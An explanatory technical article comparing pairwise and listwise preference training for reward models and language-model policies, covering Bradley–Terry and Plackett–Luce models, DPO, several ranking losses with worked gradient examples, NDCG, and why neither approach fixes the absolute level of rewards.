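# Listwise versus pairwise preference training for ranking model outputs

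## What are pairwise and listwise preference training?

Preference training teaches a machine-learning model which of its possible outputs are better, using relative judgements from people or other models instead of correct answers. In pairwise training, the model learns from comparisons of two outputs at a time, while in listwise training it learns from several outputs that a judge has ranked or scored together. Developers use both methods to train models that score outputs and the language and image models that produce them. Relative judgements are popular because they are often easier to obtain than calibrated numerical scores, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar note in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026).

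Suppose a user asks a language model why the sky is blue, and the model writes four responses, A, B, C and D. An annotator could read two of them and report "A is better than B", or read all four and report "A, then C, then B, then D". The ranking carries more information because it settles six comparisons (A over C, A over B, A over D, C over B, C over D, B over D). A ranking of $K$ responses settles $K(K-1)/2$. The annotator also has to read the prompt only once for all of those comparisons, and *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason human preference data sometimes come as ranked lists. However, ordering many texts is harder than choosing between two.

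### From judgements to scores

A reward model gives any response to any prompt a numerical score, with higher scores for better responses. A system needs these scores to evaluate new responses that nobody has compared with anything, because a judgement about A and B doesn't directly help with those. Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small layer to a language model that turns its final internal state into a single number, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes.

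To learn scores from judgements, one has to assume something about how the first give rise to the second. The usual assumption for pairs is the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a judge prefers A is

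$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} = \sigma(s_A - s_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two outputs with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being preferred, and a lead of 2 raises the higher-scoring output's probability to about 0.88. Training makes the recorded judgements as probable as possible by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})$ over the data. Because this loss depends only on the difference between scores, adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it, so scores may not be comparable across prompts.

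For rankings the counterpart is the Plackett–Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the judge picks the best of all the responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on, each time with probability proportional to the exponential of the score. If $\tau(k)$ stands for the response in position $k$, the probability of the whole ranking is

$$P(\tau) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{s_{\tau(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_{\tau(j)}}}.$$

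If A, C, B and D have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the judge picks A first with probability 0.64, then C from the remaining three with probability 0.67, then B over D with probability 0.73, which leaves D last. The probability of the full order is the product of these, about 0.31. If all the scores were equal, each of the 24 possible orders would have a probability of roughly 0.04.

With two responses the product has only two factors, and the last factor is always 1:

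$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} \times \frac{e^{s_B}}{e^{s_B}} = \sigma(s_A - s_B).$$

The Bradley–Terry model is the Plackett–Luce model for $K=2$. It also gives the probability that one response ranks above another in a longer Plackett–Luce list. For example, if rankings of four responses follow Plackett–Luce, the probability that A ranks above B, regardless of where C and D rank, is still $\sigma(s_A - s_B)$.

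Both models make strong assumptions. Neither can represent a cycle, in which judges mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no three numbers can be ordered that way. Plackett–Luce also assumes Luce's choice axiom, which states that the odds of choosing A rather than B do not depend on what else is available. The standard counterexample, which Fang and colleagues mention, is a commuter who takes the car and a red bus equally often. If a blue bus that differs only in color is added, the axiom implies that the commuter will take each of the three a third of the time, although the new bus should not reduce how often they drive. The same problem can arise with a list of responses, because responses sampled from a single model can be near-copies of one another.

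### Policies, DPO and the implicit reward

The policy is the model that writes the responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model scores these responses, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy near a frozen reference model, typically the policy from before this stage. Training therefore aims to maximise the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the policy and the reference.

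Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. They started from the known solution to the problem just described. For a reward $r(x,y)$ on response $y$ to prompt $x$, the best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ means summing over every possible response, which is too expensive to do in practice. But the equation can run the other way and give the reward in terms of the policy:

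$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, with $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

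Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ as an implicit reward in place of a reward model's score. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the DPO experiments. If training has made response A twenty times as probable as it was under the reference, its implicit reward is about 0.30. If training has halved the probability of response B, its implicit reward is about −0.07. These rewards imply a 59% chance that a judge prefers A to B. The implicit reward measures change from the reference, not how likely the policy is to write the response, so the policy may almost never produce the response with the highest implicit reward in a list.

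The derivation of DPO works for ranked lists as well as pairs, although DPO is known as a pairwise method. Substituting the implicit reward into the Plackett–Luce formula makes $Z(x)$ contribute the same factor to the numerator and denominator of every fraction, so it cancels, as it does for pairs. Rafailov and colleagues gave this listwise version in an appendix, and Liu and colleagues point out that no experiments accompanied it. DPO therefore defines the scores, and the loss on those scores can be either pairwise or listwise.

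### Data, loss and task

Anyone who trains a model on preferences must choose which judgements to collect, which loss to apply to them, and which task-level objective to judge the result by. The words "pairwise" and "listwise" tend to make it hard to tell these choices apart.

The data may be pairs, rankings or numerical ratings. Ratings can be converted into a ranking, and a ranking into pairs, but each conversion discards information that no loss function can recover. Liu and colleagues give the example of two lists with ratings of (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49), which become identical when reduced to rankings. Even so, the most common practice with rated data is to reduce it to a chosen and a rejected response, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) lists several methods that deliberately build pairs although ratings are available,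 including one that converts GPT-4's numerical ratings into preference pairs for a reward model. The evidence that this helps is mixed. Using pairs beat predicting the numbers directly in one study of mathematical reasoning and one of speech quality, but neither approach won consistently on Atari games.

A loss is pairwise if it is a sum of terms that each depend only on the scores of two responses. It is listwise if its gradient for one response depends on the scores or ranks of the whole list. The lambda-weighted loss that Liu and colleagues favour is written as a sum over pairs, but it is listwise because the weight on each pair depends on the two responses' positions in the full ranking.

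Pairwise and listwise methods come from web search. Pointwise methods predicted each document's relevance separately, pairwise methods such as RankNet (2005) learned which of two documents should come first, and listwise methods such as ListNet (2007) trained on the result list as a whole. Preference training of language models began with pairwise methods. Liu and colleagues later connected it to the search literature by treating the prompt as the query and the responses as the documents. Under this mapping, DPO on two responses is RankNet's logistic loss with the implicit reward as the score.

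The task-level objective is whatever the ranking will be used for. A reward model that picks one response out of eight has to put the best one first, and how it orders the other seven hardly matters. A reward model that guides reinforcement learning has to score text that the policy generates after the annotators have finished. Users of a DPO policy see the text it generates, not a ranking.

Data and loss are separate choices, so a pairwise loss can be applied to a list, and "pairwise training" can mean either of two practices. The first uses a single pair per prompt. In the common recipe, as Pukdee and colleagues describe it, a judge picks the best of $N$ sampled responses, which is then paired with either the worst or a random one of the others. For the four responses above, best-versus-worst keeps "A over D" and drops the other five comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry loss for this prompt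 doesn't depend on B or C. The second practice keeps the whole list and applies the pairwise loss to every pair in it, as OpenAI did with annotators' rankings for InstructGPT. Rafailov and colleagues did the same for the film-review sentiment experiment in the original DPO paper, where they sampled four completions for each of 25,000 prompts and made all six pairs from each set.

If a listwise method trains on eight responses per prompt and a pairwise method trains on two, the experiment changes both the data and the loss, so a better listwise result may have nothing to do with the loss. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by applying pointwise, pairwise and listwise losses to the same labelled lists. They sampled eight responses per prompt, used a reward model to compare every pair, and labelled each response with its average probability of winning. Their pairwise losses used every pair,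 which worked better than sampling one pair at a time.

*Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026), which concerns diffusion models (image generators that work by removing noise step by step), objects that pairwise methods keep only isolated comparisons between a winner and a loser. Training can then make the model less likely to produce an image that lost one noisy comparison, even if that image is strong among all the candidates for its prompt. This objection is fair for single pairs but weaker when the pairwise loss covers the full list, because an image's wins over other candidates then count alongside its defeats.

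"Pairwise" can also describe what a reward model takes as input. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chat models in production, contrasts two reward models that both learn from pairs. The "pointwise" model scores each response by itself, while the "pairwise" model reads two responses together and outputs which is better.

### Measuring a ranker

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that a scorer puts in the right order. Over $M$ test pairs, each with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, it is

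$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[s(x_i, y_c^{(i)}) > s(x_i, y_r^{(i)})\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Guessing scores 50%.

Best-of-$N$ means generating $N$ responses and keeping the one a scorer rates highest. (The recipe of Pukdee and colleagues uses the same idea to build training data.) The natural measure is the quality of the top pick, which researchers report in two ways. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, counts a success only when the preferred response outscores every alternative. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), a trained reward model chooses among eight responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts, and two other reward models grade the choice. This second method gives credit for a near-best pick, but it relies on the graders, whose errors may overlap with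 those of the model they grade.

NDCG, normalised discounted cumulative gain, comes from web search and scores the whole order while counting the top most. Each response has a label $\psi_i$ for its quality and a rank $\tau(i)$ in the scorer's order. In the usual form,

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{2^{\psi_i}-1}{\log_2(1+\tau(i))}, \qquad \text{NDCG} = \frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the ideal order}}.$$

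The numerator grows steeply with the quality of a response, and the denominator reduces the contribution of responses further down the ranking. Dividing by the best achievable value scales each prompt's score to between 0 and 1.

These measures can rank two scorers differently. Suppose the true order is A, C, B, D, with labels 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| Scorer's order | Pairwise accuracy | Best response on top? | NDCG |
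|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B, D | 5 of 6 (83%) | No | 0.84 |
| A, D, B, C | 3 of 6 (50%) | Yes | 0.94 |

The scorer that does no better than chance on pairs picks the best response and has the higher NDCG. But NDCG depends on the labels, which a ranking alone does not contain. If C's label is raised from 2 to 2.9, so that C is nearly as good as A, the order that starts with C has the higher NDCG, at 0.98 compared with 0.89 for the order that puts C last.

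## What does each loss push a model's scores to do?

Gradient descent can't maximise a ranking metric such as NDCG directly. Burges, Ragno and Le (2006), in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions*, point out that such metrics depend on the scores only through the order they produce. Raising one score slightly usually doesn't change the order, so the metric doesn't change and its gradient is zero. Training therefore needs a loss that varies with small changes in the scores.

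A loss's push on a response's score is the negative derivative of the loss with respect to that score. Gradient descent acts to raise the score when the push is positive and lower it when the push is negative, more strongly when the push is larger. A model's scores all depend on the same parameters, so they can't move independently, and the actual change in a score may differ from its push. When the score is DPO's implicit reward, the push on the response's log-probability is $\beta$ times the push on the score.

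Suppose the true order of three responses is A, B, C, with quality labels of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the model currently gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0. Five common losses then have these values and pushes:

| Loss | Value | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise logistic | 0.753 | +0.388 | 0 | −0.388 |
| Pairwise hinge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plackett–Luce (ListMLE) | 0.721 | +0.335 | +0.024 | −0.359 |
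| Softmax (ListNet) | 0.741 | +0.001 | +0.089 | −0.090 |
| Lambda-weighted logistic | 0.148 | +0.118 | −0.044 | −0.074 |

The model already ranks the responses correctly, so NDCG is at its maximum of 1, yet four of the five losses still change the scores. Of those four, one leaves the score of B, the middle response, unchanged, two raise it and one lowers it.

The values in different rows aren't comparable because they depend on conventions. For example, Liu and colleagues sum the logistic loss over all pairs, while *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) divides it by the number of pairs, which would turn 0.753 into 0.251.

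### Pairwise logistic and hinge losses

The pairwise logistic loss adds up one Bradley–Terry term for every pair in which response $i$ should rank above response $j$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logistic}} = \sum_{i \succ j} \log\!\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right).$$

Each term pushes $s_i$ up and $s_j$ down by the same amount, $\sigma(-(s_i-s_j))$, which is the probability that the Bradley–Terry model currently assigns to the wrong ordering. This amount is 0.5 when the two scores are equal, 0.27 when the better response leads by 1, and 0.12 when it leads by 2. It approaches 1 when the worse response leads by a wide margin.

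In the example, A gets an upward push of 0.27 from its pair with B and 0.12 from its pair with C. B gets an upward push of 0.27 from its pair with C and a downward push of 0.27 from its pair with A. These cancel because B's score is exactly halfway between the other two. If B's score were 1.5, the downward push would be larger and B would move back towards the middle. The label values don't affect this, so B would stay at the midpoint even if its label were 0.9 and it were nearly as good as A.

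The pairwise hinge loss replaces the smooth curve with a fixed margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \sum_{i \succ j} \max\!\big(0,\; 1-(s_i-s_j)\big).$$

Each pair pushes the better response's score up and the worse response's score down, both with a strength of 1, until the better response leads by at least 1. In the example, every lead is at least 1, so the loss is zero and training on this prompt stops. Two of the leads are exactly 1, where the derivative is undefined, and the table follows the usual convention of setting it to zero. If B's score dropped to 0.8, its lead over C would be less than 1, and the loss would push B up and C down with a strength of 1.

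Liu and colleagues show that with two responses, and the implicit reward as the score, the hinge loss is the loss of a normalised version of SLiC, an alternative to DPO. The effect of a margin of 1 depends on $\beta$. They set $\beta = 0.05$, so a lead of 1 means that the log-ratios of the two responses differ by 20. The ratio of the better response's probability to the worse one's must then be about 485 million times as large under the policy as under the reference model. Because a response's probability is a product over its tokens, this takes a factor of only about 1.5 per token over 50 tokens.

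The logistic loss can also have a margin. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives a version that subtracts a margin $m$ from the score difference before applying the logistic function. The push then falls to one half when the lead reaches $m$, rather than when the scores are equal, but never to zero.

Under either loss, adding a fourth response creates new pairs, but the A–B pair goes on contributing exactly what it did before.

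### The Plackett–Luce loss

Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*, introduced this loss to web search under the name ListMLE. In the training of language models it appears both in the listwise version of DPO and in a method called PRO, as Liu and colleagues show. It is the negative log of the Plackett–Luce probability of the observed ranking $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ s_{\tau(k)} - \log \sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_{\tau(j)}} \right].$$

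Each value of $k$ is a stage at which the model should pick the best response still available. The push on the response in position $i$ collects its contributions from every stage in which it takes part:

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}}{\partial s_{\tau(i)}} = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{e^{s_{\tau(i)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_{\tau(j)}}}.$$

The 1 is the reward for the response being the correct choice at its own stage. The sum subtracts the response's probability of being chosen at that stage and at every earlier stage, where a better response was the correct choice.

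With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the model picks A first with probability 0.665, B with probability 0.245 and C with probability 0.090. The first stage therefore pushes A up by 0.335, B down by 0.245 and C down by 0.090. In the second stage only B and C remain. The model gives B a probability of 0.731, so this stage pushes B up by 0.269 and C down by the same amount. The two stages nearly cancel for B, leaving a net upward push of 0.024.

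In the first stage of the Plackett–Luce loss, A's rivals share a single downward push, and the higher-scoring rival receives more of it. The pairwise logistic loss pushes each rival down separately. The difference is large for long lists. If the best of eight responses has a very low score, the pairwise logistic loss can push it up by nearly 7, almost 1 for each rival, while the Plackett–Luce loss can push it up by at most 1. The Plackett–Luce loss can push the worst response down at every stage, because that response competes in all of them.

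Two features of the Plackett–Luce loss matter for tasks that depend on the top of the list. It uses only the order of the labels, so labels of 1, 0.5 and 0 push the scores exactly as labels of 1, 0.99 and 0 do. It also counts every stage equally, however useful it is to get that stage right. In the example, swapping the scores of A and B raises the loss from 0.72 to 1.53, and swapping those of B and C raises it to 1.72. The loss is higher for the mistake at the bottom, although that mistake cuts NDCG only to 0.96, while swapping A and B cuts it to 0.83. The pairwise logistic loss is 1.75 for both mistakes.

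A simple modification keeps only the early stages. If a judge reports only the best response, the likelihood of that choice is the first stage alone, and if a judge ranks the top $k$, the loss uses the first $k$ stages. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) builds training objectives for language models from both kinds of judgement and compares their gradients with DPO's. In the example, keeping only the first stage changes the small upward push on B to a downward push of 0.245, because the data no longer include a preference for B over C.

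### The softmax loss

The softmax loss compares two probability distributions over the list. One comes from the model's scores and gives each response its probability of being picked first:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}.$$

The other is a target distribution $t$ that comes from the labels. The loss is the cross-entropy between them, and its gradient is unusually simple:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{softmax}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} t_i \log p_i, \qquad -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{softmax}}}{\partial s_i} = t_i - p_i.$$

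The softmax loss raises a response's score if the model gives the response less than its target share of probability, and lowers it if the model gives more. *Learning to Rank*, the 2007 paper behind ListNet, calls the probability of being picked first the "top one probability" and bases its loss on it. *Modeling Label Ambiguity for Neural List-Wise Learning to Rank* (2017) treats the two listwise losses, ListNet and ListMLE, as built on the same Plackett–Luce distribution. If the target puts all its weight on the best response, the softmax loss equals the first stage of the Plackett–Luce loss.

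Liu and colleagues make the targets by dividing each label by the sum of the labels, so labels of 1, 0.5 and 0 become targets of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The model already gives A 0.665, close to its target, so the push on A is only 0.001. B has 0.245, below its target of 0.333, so the loss pushes B's score up and C's down. The softmax loss therefore narrows A's lead over B, whereas the logistic and Plackett–Luce losses widen it.

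However, this result depends on how one turns labels into targets. Another option is to apply a softmax to the labels as well, which gives targets of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The loss then pushes A down by 0.16 and raises B and C, even though A is the best response and the order is already correct. A softmax of labels between 0 and 1 is always fairly flat, so a model trained on it learns fairly flat preferences. Dividing the labels by a small temperature first makes the targets sharper.

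The softmax loss has some theoretical support for search and recommendation, where most items count as irrelevant. *NDCG-Consistent Softmax Approximation with Accelerated Convergence* (Pu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) cites proofs that the loss bounds NDCG on a logarithmic scale and is consistent with DCG.

### The Lambda-weighted loss

The Lambda-weighted loss starts from the pairwise logistic loss and gives each pair a weight $\Delta_{ij}$:

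$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda} = \sum_{i \succ j} \Delta_{ij} \log\!\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = \left|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\right| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau(i))}-\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau(j))}\right|.$$

As in the formula for NDCG, $\psi_i$ is a response's label and $\tau(i)$ is its rank under the model's current scores. The weight $\Delta_{ij}$ is how much DCG would change if the two responses swapped places. Each pair now pushes its two responses' scores apart with strength $\Delta_{ij}\,\sigma(-(s_i-s_j))$. This weighting comes from LambdaRank, a search method based on RankNet. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) describes how LambdaRank was developed.

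In the example the gains $2^{\psi}-1$ are 1, 0.414 and 0, and the discount factors for the three ranks are 1, 0.631 and 0.5. The weights follow by multiplication:

- A–B: $0.586 \times 0.369 = 0.216$
- B–C: $0.414 \times 0.131 = 0.054$
- A–C: $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$

The A–B pair has almost exactly four times the weight of the B–C pair. Most of this comes from the discounts, which change 2.8 times as much between first and second place as between second and third. The gains contribute a further factor of 1.4. The loss lowers B's score because the downward push from its pair with A is stronger than the upward push from its pair with C. The loss also penalizes mistakes at the top more heavily. Swapping the scores of A and B raises it from 0.15 to 0.35, while swapping those of B and C raises it to 0.22.

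The weights depend on the labels as well as the ranks. The two lists from Liu and colleagues have labels of (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49). If the model's scores are the same for both lists, the Lambda-weighted loss pushes the top two responses apart about 58 times as hard in the first list as in the second. A logistic or Plackett–Luce loss pushes them apart equally hard in both.

This loss is listwise because the weight on each pair depends on the other responses in the list. Zhao and colleagues list it among the pairwise objectives, presumably because the formula is a sum over pairs. Suppose we add a fourth response and the model gives it a score of 3, the highest in the list. A now ranks second and B third. Their scores and labels haven't changed, but the weight on their pair falls from 0.216 to 0.077, because swapping two responses lower down the list changes DCG less.

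The ranks in the weights come from the model's scores, so they change during training, whereas Plackett–Luce uses the fixed order in the data. While the ranks stay the same, the weights are constant, so differentiating the formula with $\Delta_{ij}$ held fixed gives the exact gradient. When two scores cross, the weights on other pairs can jump, which can make the loss jump too.

### Differentiable approximations of NDCG

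One can also maximise a smooth approximation of NDCG instead of weighting pairs. The difficulty is that NDCG depends on each response's rank, which changes in whole steps. Zhao and colleagues describe two ways to handle this.

ApproxNDCG replaces the rank of response $j$ with a soft count of the responses above it:

$$\hat{\tau}(j) = 1 + \sum_{i \neq j} \sigma\big(\alpha(s_i - s_j)\big).$$

The term for response $i$ is close to 1 if $i$ scores far above $j$ and close to 0 if it scores far below. The soft ranks then replace the true ranks in the usual formula for NDCG. The constant $\alpha$ controls how closely the soft ranks match the true ones. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, $\alpha = 1$ gives soft ranks of 1.39, 2 and 2.61, while $\alpha = 25$, the value Zhao and colleagues use, gives 1, 2 and 3 to many decimal places.

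NeuralNDCG, the basis of their own method, leaves the positions alone and instead blurs which response occupies each of them. It builds a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is roughly the probability that response $j$ takes position $i$. With $K$ responses, row $i$ is

$$\hat{P}_{i} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(K+1-2i)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{a}}{T}\right), \qquad a_j = \sum_{l=1}^{K} |s_j - s_l|,$$

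where $T$ is a temperature. At $T=1$, the first row for the example is 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, so the top position is 72% A. Its expected gain is $0.72 \times 1 + 0.27 \times 0.414$, or about 0.83 instead of the full 1. Every row sums to 1, but the columns may not. B's shares of the three positions add up to 1.11, as if the list contained slightly more than one B. A procedure called Sinkhorn scaling corrects this by rescaling the matrix until the columns also sum to 1. The loss is then minus the discounted sum of expected gains, divided by the DCG of the ideal order.

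Both methods trade accuracy against a usable gradient. Lowering the temperature brings the approximation closer to true NDCG but makes the gradients more variable, Zhao and colleagues note. The formula for ApproxNDCG shows a further difficulty. The derivative of each soft count is $\alpha\,\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is tiny when the argument is far from zero *in either direction*. With $\alpha = 25$, a score gap of 0.1 still produces a strong push, but a gap of 1 produces practically none, even if the pair is in the wrong order. The logistic loss does the opposite and pushes hardest on the pairs that are most wrong. It is also convex in the scores, as are the ListNet and ListMLE losses, so moving the scores downhill can't trap them in a poor local minimum. ApproxNDCG gives up that guarantee. (With a neural network, none of these losses is convex in the parameters.)

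### Finite and infinite optima

The next table shows what happens when the scores keep the same correct order but spread out.

| Scores of A, B, C | Pairwise logistic | Plackett–Luce | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.753 | 0.721 | 0.741 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.272 | 0.270 | 0.810 |
| 20, 10, 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 3.333 |

When responses are always ranked in the same order, the logistic and Plackett–Luce losses approach zero as the gaps between scores grow but never reach it, so no finite set of scores is best. The Lambda-weighted loss behaves the same way because its weights stop changing once the order is right. A perfectly consistent ranking therefore does not determine how far apart the scores should be. In practice, developers stop training after a limited number of steps, which keeps the gaps finite. Disagreement in the data also limits the gaps. If judges prefer A to B 70% of the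 time, the logistic loss for that pair is lowest when the gap is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85.

The hinge loss has many finite optima, since any scores that separate every pair by at least 1 bring it to zero.

The softmax loss pushes scores toward specific gaps. It is lowest when $p_i = t_i$ for every response, which makes the difference between two scores equal to the log of the ratio of their targets. A's target is twice B's, so A should lead B by $\log 2$, or 0.69, less than its current lead of 1. But this optimum is finite only if every target is above zero. C's target is zero, which the softmax can approach but never reach, so the loss pushes C down indefinitely. If C's label were 0.1, A's ideal lead over C would be $\log 10$, or 2.3, and the whole list would have a finite optimum. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, each label is the response's average probability of winning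 against the others, which is normally above zero.

One can also add a penalty that makes large scores costly. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* does this for diffusion models, where the implicit reward measures how much better the model removes noise from an image than the reference model does. Its method, Diffusion LAIR, turns the rewards of $K$ images into softmax shares $p_i$ and subtracts the average share, which leaves weights $w_i = p_i - 1/K$ that sum to zero. It then minimises

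$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i s_i + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i^2, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \quad s_i^* = \frac{K}{2\lambda}\,w_i.$$

With the labels 1, 0.5 and 0 as rewards, a temperature of 1 and $\lambda = 0.5$, the target scores are 0.52, −0.08 and −0.44. B's target is slightly negative because its share, 0.31, is just under a third. Doubling $\lambda$ halves all three targets, so the developer can use it to set directly how far training should move the model. These optima assume that the scores can move freely, which is only approximately true in a network with shared parameters.

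### Listwise losses and the absolute level of rewards

Listwise training, like pairwise training, does not recover the absolute level of the reward, despite a common claim that it does. Roitman correctly writes that pairwise Bradley–Terry models learn only differences in reward, but is wrong that "listwise models learn absolute reward scale".

To check this, add a constant $c$ to every score for a prompt. Each factor in the Plackett–Luce probability becomes

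$$\frac{e^{s_{\tau(k)}+c}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_{\tau(j)}+c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{s_{\tau(k)}}}{e^{c}\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_{\tau(j)}}} = \frac{e^{s_{\tau(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_{\tau(j)}}}.$$

A constant $c$ added to every score cancels at every stage, for a list of any length, so a longer ranking supplies more comparisons but no information about $c$. For example, scores of 102, 101 and 100 give exactly the same loss as 2, 1 and 0. The $Z(x)$ term in listwise DPO cancels in the same way, as *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) notes.

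The gradients show the same thing. *PACER* (2026), a paper on inferring cause and effect that uses the Plackett–Luce model, proves that the model's gradients over a list always sum to zero. Every row in the table at the start of this section also sums to zero, including the softmax and Lambda-weighted rows. Those losses and the two approximations of NDCG also depend only on score differences. None of these losses directly pushes a list's average score up or down.

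The claim is a little stronger if "scale" means the size of the gaps between scores. Multiplying all the scores by 2 changes the Plackett–Luce loss, so data in which judges sometimes disagree can determine how large the gaps should be. A gap of 1 means that the odds of preferring the better response are $e$ to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. But the Bradley–Terry model fixes the size of the gaps in the same way. Contrary to Roitman's suggestion, a single ranking doesn't capture how much better the first response is than the third, as the two lists from Liu and colleagues show. Numerical labels can capture this if the loss uses them.

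Some uses of a reward model don't depend on the absolute level of its scores. Best-of-$N$ compares responses to a single prompt, so adding the same constant to all their scores doesn't change which one wins. The constant also has no effect in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and subtracts their average reward from each response's reward. Roitman recommends listwise reward models for GRPO, but the supposed advantage of having an absolute level would make no difference there.

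Other uses need a given score to mean the same thing for every prompt. For example, Roitman's sample code for selecting training data keeps the best of 16 responses only if its score exceeds a fixed threshold. Neither pairwise nor listwise preferences ensure that scores are comparable in this way. In practice, the network's shared parameters may make score levels roughly consistent across prompts, but the loss does not require this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which proves the invariance for Bradley–Terry, recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and its effects in use, rather than reading its raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

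Fixing the overall level of the scores requires an additional constraint. A pointwise loss such as $\sum_i (\psi_i - s_i)^2$, which Liu and colleagues include among their baselines, ties each score to its own label. The quadratic penalty in Diffusion LAIR makes the target scores sum to zero. Roitman describes reward centering, which subtracts the average reward or adds a loss term that penalises averages away from zero. Centering sets a common reference point, but it doesn't show whether the typical response to one prompt is better than the typical response to another.

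For a policy, leaving the level of the scores unconstrained can do harm, since the probabilities of all the listed responses can fall together without changing the loss. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) traces some collapses in text generation to this kind of shared shift.

### Computing cost

Training on every pair in a list usually adds little computation, even though the number of pairs grows with the square of the list's length. A reward model that reads one response at a time needs $K$ scores for a list of $K$ responses, and those scores serve all $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. Eight responses need 8 evaluations and yield 28 pairs. Calculating 28 logistic terms takes negligible time compared with running a large language model even once.

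The amount of computation rises only if the software handles each pair as a separate training example. The model then evaluates both responses in each of the 28 pairs, which makes 56 evaluations, seven for each response. Keeping the list together avoids this repetition for both pairwise and listwise losses. For DPO-style scores, the frozen reference model also has to evaluate each response, but it can do this once, before training begins.

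Once the responses have been scored, the losses differ little in how much computation they need, and the differences don't matter for a list of eight. The softmax loss needs one sum over the list. The Plackett–Luce loss needs $K$ sums, but a running total from the bottom of the ranking upwards gives all of them in one pass. The logistic and Lambda-weighted losses go through every pair, and NeuralNDCG fills a $K \times K$ matrix and then rescales it repeatedly. In recommendation systems with enormous catalogues, even the softmax loss's single sum takes a lot of computation, and Pu and colleagues discuss methods that sample part of the catalogue instead.

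Memory can be a tighter limit than time. A loss on a full list depends on all $K$ scores, so the simplest implementation keeps the intermediate results of all $K$ evaluations until it has the gradient. To save memory, an implementation can first compute the scores, storing nothing else, and then compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each score. It then runs the responses through the model again one at a time, using each response's derivative to compute its contribution to the gradient. This takes one extra evaluation per response.

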